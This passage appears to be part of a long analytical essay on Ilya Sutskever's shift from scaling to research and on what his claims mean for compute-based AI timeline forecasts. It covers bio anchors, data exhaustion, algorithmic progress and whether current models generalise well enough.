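### Brains and bodies

To suggest that something other than pre-training could scale, Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. Across mammals the two follow a power law:

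brain mass = c × (body mass)^k

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope k. With k at 0.75, a common estimate for mammals, an animal ten times as heavy has a brain about 5.6 times as heavy. Non-human primates lie close to the same line. Hominids, the group that includes humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, follow a steeper line. Sutskever took this as a precedent, since biology had found a different kind of scaling. He said AI researchers had so far scaled only the first thing they learned how to scale. The LessWrong post *An observation on self-play* likewise concludes that machine learning has several scaling laws and that researchers have found only one.

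The graph is weak evidence for anything more than that possibility. Body mass isn't a resource for learning, as compute and data are, and brain mass isn't a measure of ability. The hominids are also a few closely related species with a narrow range of body sizes, spread over millions of years. Their line is steep partly because brains grew over time while bodies changed much less, which is different from one design responding to more resources.

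Branwen drew the opposite lesson from biology, citing the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain to support the view that scaling up is enough. Both descriptions could be true, since a brain can keep the ordinary primate design and still be unusually large for its body. In that case, hominids became intelligent largely through scale, and the steeper slope is not evidence that AI needs a new method.

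### Back to research in 2025

Sutskever set out his revised view most fully in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said it was now the age of research again, "just with big computers".

His dates for these periods are loose. A year earlier, he had told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling", as quoted in Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, so the two versions put most of the same decade in different periods. In both versions, the easy gains from a known recipe were over. He had also told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

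Sutskever attributed the age of scaling partly to companies' preference for a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". Pre-training gave them a recipe, and a company that added more compute and data could be confident of getting a better model. Spending on research offers no such assurance, because a manager can only tell researchers to go and come up with something. Scaling also drew everyone into the same work, until there were "more companies than ideas". If he is right, companies' enormous spending on scaling is weak evidence that it is the best route to general intelligence, since they would have had reason to prefer it even if another route were better.

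Sutskever accepted that models with 100 times the scale would be different, but did not believe that "everything would be transformed". The scaling laws cannot settle this because they predict only the loss, which by Kaplan and colleagues' figures would fall by about a fifth with 100 times the compute. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was about as large in parameters, gives some reason to doubt his view. His view depends on the next step being different, either because the data have run out or because scale does not fix the remaining weakness.

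Reinforcement learning complicates his division into periods, because companies were by then scaling that too. He thought, based on "what people say on Twitter", that they already used more compute for it than for pre-training. A model may take many thousands of steps to attempt one problem and learn only a little from the result. He hesitated to call this scaling and preferred to ask whether it was the most productive use of the compute.

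*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reasonably objects to Twitter as a source, but raises a concern about what follows if the rumour is true. When reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, developers could multiply it without increasing the total much. If it takes half the budget, using ten times as much makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large, and using a hundred times as much makes it about 50 times as large.

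### Models that generalise worse than people

In 2025, Sutskever objected mainly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. For example, a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that developers had designed their reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind to get good scores at launch. He thought this was a problem because the skills models learned from those tasks often did not carry over to other work.

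Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate more.

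The example doesn't isolate the effect of practice. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours is probably unusually talented, and that talent would explain the better career. Patel asked what the second student had done before those 100 hours that a model's training lacks. Sutskever answered that such people have the "it" factor, but this doesn't explain the difference.

He made a better argument when they discussed evolution. People may learn to see and move so quickly because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have prepared them for it. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours starts with excellent vision. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically, and people still learn them reliably from little data. Sutskever concluded that people may "just have better machine learning, period". This argument also has a gap,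 since evolution may have given people more general skills, such as planning or handling symbols, that also help with mathematics. Still, it gives a reason to look for a better way of learning and not only for more data.

One improvement Sutskever discussed was the value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas the simplest reinforcement learning gives no feedback until the final score. He linked value functions to emotion, citing a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. The forum post questions whether the damage spared the man's other thinking, and unless that is known, the case is weak evidence about emotion. Sutskever did not rely much on the case. He thought a value function would make training faster, but that a developer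 could get the same results more slowly without one. He saw poor generalisation as a more fundamental problem.

This objection goes further than the one about data. His 2014 theorem guaranteed good results only on new cases from the same source as the training cases, but in 2025 he wanted models to be competent well outside their training cases. He had also changed what he meant by success. Pre-training improved a model at nearly everything at once, and he thought this had encouraged people to picture general intelligence as a finished mind that can already do every job. He said that a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns on the job. He now wanted something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that could go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

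Even so, he still argued from the brain. In 2014 he used it as evidence that a good network exists, and in 2025 as evidence that a better way of learning exists. In 2014, however, he could name the training method, backpropagation, and show results. In 2025 he said he had "a lot of opinions" about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. He expected current methods to keep improving and then "peter out" before reaching it.

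Another forum post, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, complains that he predicts superhuman learners without giving evidence or any engineering principles. The *Highlights* post guesses that his company has no great ideas that its rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this. That is only a guess, but the secrecy does prevent outsiders from examining his proposed solution, so they can examine only his account of the problem.

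### Scaling again

Sutskever co-founded that company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. SSI has always presented itself as a laboratory with "one goal and one product". Scaling was part of its plan from the start, since keeping safety ahead of capabilities is meant to let it "scale in peace".

In the 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that testing a new idea does not require the largest computers. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. Patel replied that people came to accept the transformer only as researchers tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from an idea that fails at scale. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else, but he accepted that building the very best system takes much more compute.

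On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia would invest in SSI and give it access to its Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post by SSI that gives a timetable of 12 months.

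This proposal is largely consistent with his revised claim. He had doubted that scaling the existing recipe 100 times would transform everything, and he was now proposing ten times more compute for what the announcement calls a new research direction. He had never denied that a good recipe would benefit from scale. By his account, the years of research were meant to find something to scale, and SSI had found it.

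The deal is also consistent with Patel's argument. If an idea has to be tested at scale before anyone can trust it, SSI may need the extra compute to find out whether its research works, and "worth scaling" would then express a hope more than report a result. The companies' statements don't make clear which it is. Nvidia says it invested after "rare access" to SSI's research, which is some sign of quality, but Nvidia also makes the chips that SSI will use. Neither company published a result that would let others compare the new method with the old one.

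In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described SSI's product as not yet unveiled. The company had still not released a model by early December 2026.

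## What the claim contributes to AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Sutskever's 2014 claim changes what a forecaster has to predict, though it contains no dates. If enough scale guarantees success, a forecaster can estimate when AI will match people by estimating when someone will have enough compute and data, without foreseeing which discoveries are missing or who will make them. Compute and data have both grown steadily enough to extrapolate.

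Forecasters usually count effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute, so a method that halves the compute required doubles effective compute. The waiting time is then

years = log(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

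Suppose, for illustration, that the AI in question needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training runs. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, the largest runs will reach that level in about 6.6 years. If better algorithms also multiply effective compute by six each year, total growth is 24-fold a year and the time falls to about 2.9 years.

| Assumed gap | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Plus 3-fold algorithmic progress | Plus 6-fold algorithmic progress |
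|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000-fold | 6.6 years | 3.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10.0 years | 5.6 years | 4.3 years |

At the fastest growth rate, a hundredfold error in the gap moves the date by only a year and a half. The method still relies on an assumed gap, even if this small shift makes it look robust. The 2014 slide doesn't give a number for "very big" or define success, so it provides neither a threshold nor a specific event to forecast.

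The meaning of the date also depends on how much of the claim is true. It is a latest date if scale is sufficient but a better method could arrive first, and an earliest date if scale is necessary but something else is missing.

### Forecasts that count compute

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could observe how much computing this would require, so she based several guesses on biology. Most start from the computing power of a human brain and vary the length of task the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. One estimates all the computing that animal brains did over evolution, counting only nematode worms because other animals barely change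 the total. She weighted the guesses and reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. She expected about 3.6-fold growth a year, while the research group Epoch AI later estimated 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithmic progress would add only 30% a year, when it roughly tripled efficiency each year.

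Cotra's main source for that input was a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the network Sutskever helped build. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered the rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap in 2020, takes 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 update of her model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

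This correction changes the growth rate but not the estimate of how much compute is needed. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of the required compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Even at 10.7-fold growth a year, that range covers 19 years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The post replies to Astral Codex Ten, which argues that the extreme guesses cancel out, leaving roughly the estimate based on a human brain planning over hours or days, but allows that this may have been luck.

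Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set his capability threshold by analogy with school years rather than biology in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series he dedicated to Sutskever. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold combined. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason at length and use tools. He argued that AI had gone from a preschooler's level with GPT-2 to a bright high-school student's with GPT-4, and that a similar jump by 2027 could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. He also warned that a shortage of data might stop the trend. Because spending could not keep multiplying for long, he thought a breakthrough was most likely during the years of fastest growth.

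More recent forecasters tie the threshold to measured performance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those programmers. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

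Some of Cotra's own recent forecasts also proved too slow. In January 2026, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

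In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He expected existing methods to stall before then, though companies might still earn "stupendous revenue" from them. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, it will be about 600 times larger after five years, but he had just said that 100 times more would not transform everything. So even his earliest date depends on someone finding a better way for AI to learn, which can't be predicted from growth in compute. The forecasts for 2027 concern a different milestone, the automation of AI research. They and Sutskever's forecast could both be right if automated researchers then spent several years looking for the better way to learn that he thinks is missing.

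### Whether the data will run out

Sutskever's 2014 condition requires a very big dataset as well as a big neural network, so a forecast that counts only compute leaves out half of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

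If text has to grow with the square root of physical compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, then training with 10,000 times the compute needs 100 times the text. Starting from Llama 3, that is 1,500 trillion tokens, five times the estimated stock. In the faster case in the worked example, better methods supply most of the gain, so physical compute grows only about 56-fold in 2.9 years and the text requirement rises to about 110 trillion tokens. Rapid algorithmic progress can therefore bring the date forward and avoid the shortage, as long as the new methods don't need more text.

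Developers can also reuse text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that up to four passes over a dataset worked almost as well as fresh text, after which further repetition helped less and less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how far unlimited compute could go with a fixed 200 million tokens. They penalised large weights much more strongly than usual and, as Sutskever's team had done for translation, averaged several networks. They estimated that this would match a standard recipe given about five times as much data. Their dataset was tiny by commercial standards, so the gain may differ at full scale.

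OpenAI's published losses are the best evidence from a leading developer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that pre-training still works, but the losses fell less steadily than that title suggests. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, and that the large improvement began with GPT-5.3. According to Cotra and Denain, loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026.

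At the 2026 pace, it would take about five or six months for the loss to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. It would take roughly three years at the earlier pace.

The recent pace may not last. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Catching up this way would produce the same bend in the curve, but the faster pace would then fade. Some of the bend might also come from the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the test set is small. The test set also consists of OpenAI's own code, so results on it are weak evidence of how well the models predict other kinds of writing.

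According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, two broad indices of capability show no matching acceleration. METR researchers suggest, as an explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most capability tests let a model write at length.

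OpenAI's next few models should help settle this. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 pace, on ordinary prose as well as code, a forecaster should worry less about data and expect capable AI sooner. A return to the earlier pace would support the catching-up explanation and suggest that capable AI will arrive later.

### Whether scale or method is doing the work

Scale and method both raise effective compute, but physical compute needs chips, electricity and money, while better methods need successful research. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations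 in training.

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. A model just under Kaplan's figure therefore used at most about 330 times as much compute, which is 2.6-fold growth a year. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would have given about 2,200 times as much. The comparison is between two companies, and some Claude models were larger, but it suggests that leading models have needed less physical compute than outsiders assumed. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, better methods would account for about two thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

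However, estimates of algorithmic progress vary enormously. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold yearly gain for developers matching a level that someone else has already reached. A commenter objects that its method gives individual results from about 1.2 to more than 10^16. In the worked example, replacing the sixfold gain with Cotra's old 30% gives 5.6 years, while a sixtyfold gain gives 1.7 years.

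Gains from method are also hard to separate from gains from scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which is a change of method but can use a great deal of compute. Some methods also pay off only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the made-up example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. Someone who measured the gain in the larger run would credit the method with an improvement that also required scale.

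Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress too, even if the final training runs stayed small.

This matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over the research. Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that pre-training will see an avalanche of fundamental advances, as mathematics has, as soon as 2027. To test whether such progress would feed on itself, Davidson divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In his simple model, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips if this ratio is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

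He proposes measuring the first of those rates fairly by training new methods with the previous year's compute. In one of his invented examples, a company's usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3-fold, and the fairer one gives 2.5-fold. He expects the real correction to be small too. If companies published such comparisons and the gains remained at fixed compute, forecasters could put more weight on early dates and less on the construction of data centres. If most of the gains disappeared, progress would depend on continued construction, and forecasters would have to move their dates later whenever construction slowed.

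### Whether current methods generalise well enough

More data and more efficient training don't bring the date closer if the resulting models fail outside the tasks they were trained on. This was Sutskever's main objection in 2025, and the strongest evidence against a simple version of it comes from mathematics. Models won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, although all of them failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Pachocki credits a later OpenAI model with groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news's summary of his post.

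These models did more than repeat solved problems, because a model cannot recall the answer to a new problem from its training set. In January 2026 Cotra thought AI would probably solve the hardest problem in that year's Olympiad, but would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Groundbreaking results suggest that the second forecast was too cautious.

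But mathematics suits current training unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can score huge numbers of attempts automatically. Sutskever's complaint was also partly about how much practice a model needs, and a proof reached after enormous training doesn't show that models need less. Epoch AI gives a related explanation for why it found no acceleration on the unusual programming problems, saying that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

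Open-ended work has no such automatic score. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that a senior researcher can teach a junior one by talking and showing code, without a checkable reward at each step, while training a model takes a laborious, custom process. To address this, he thought developers could either keep adding more varied training tasks or find a way to make practice on one task improve performance on others. A forecaster can extrapolate the first approach, but the second requires the kind of discovery Sutskever is looking for.

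Sutskever's evidence was that models did well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. By contrast, Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue. She expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a yearly rate of about $17 billion in December, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects that part of the error came from starting with too low a figure. Revenue is also an imprecise measure of generalisation, since customers may be paying mostly for work that models have practised heavily, such as programming.

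AI research is the crucial case for timelines, and it is partly verifiable. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers loss, but someone still has to choose which question is worth months of compute. If the measurable part is enough, current methods could automate the search for whatever they lack, and Sutskever's 5 to 20 years would be too long. Forecasters should move towards 2027 if models trained mainly on checkable problems begin to match skilled people at open-ended work they weren't trained on. Another year or two of mathematical advances without much improvement on such open-ended work would favour Sutskever's range, however much compute developers added.
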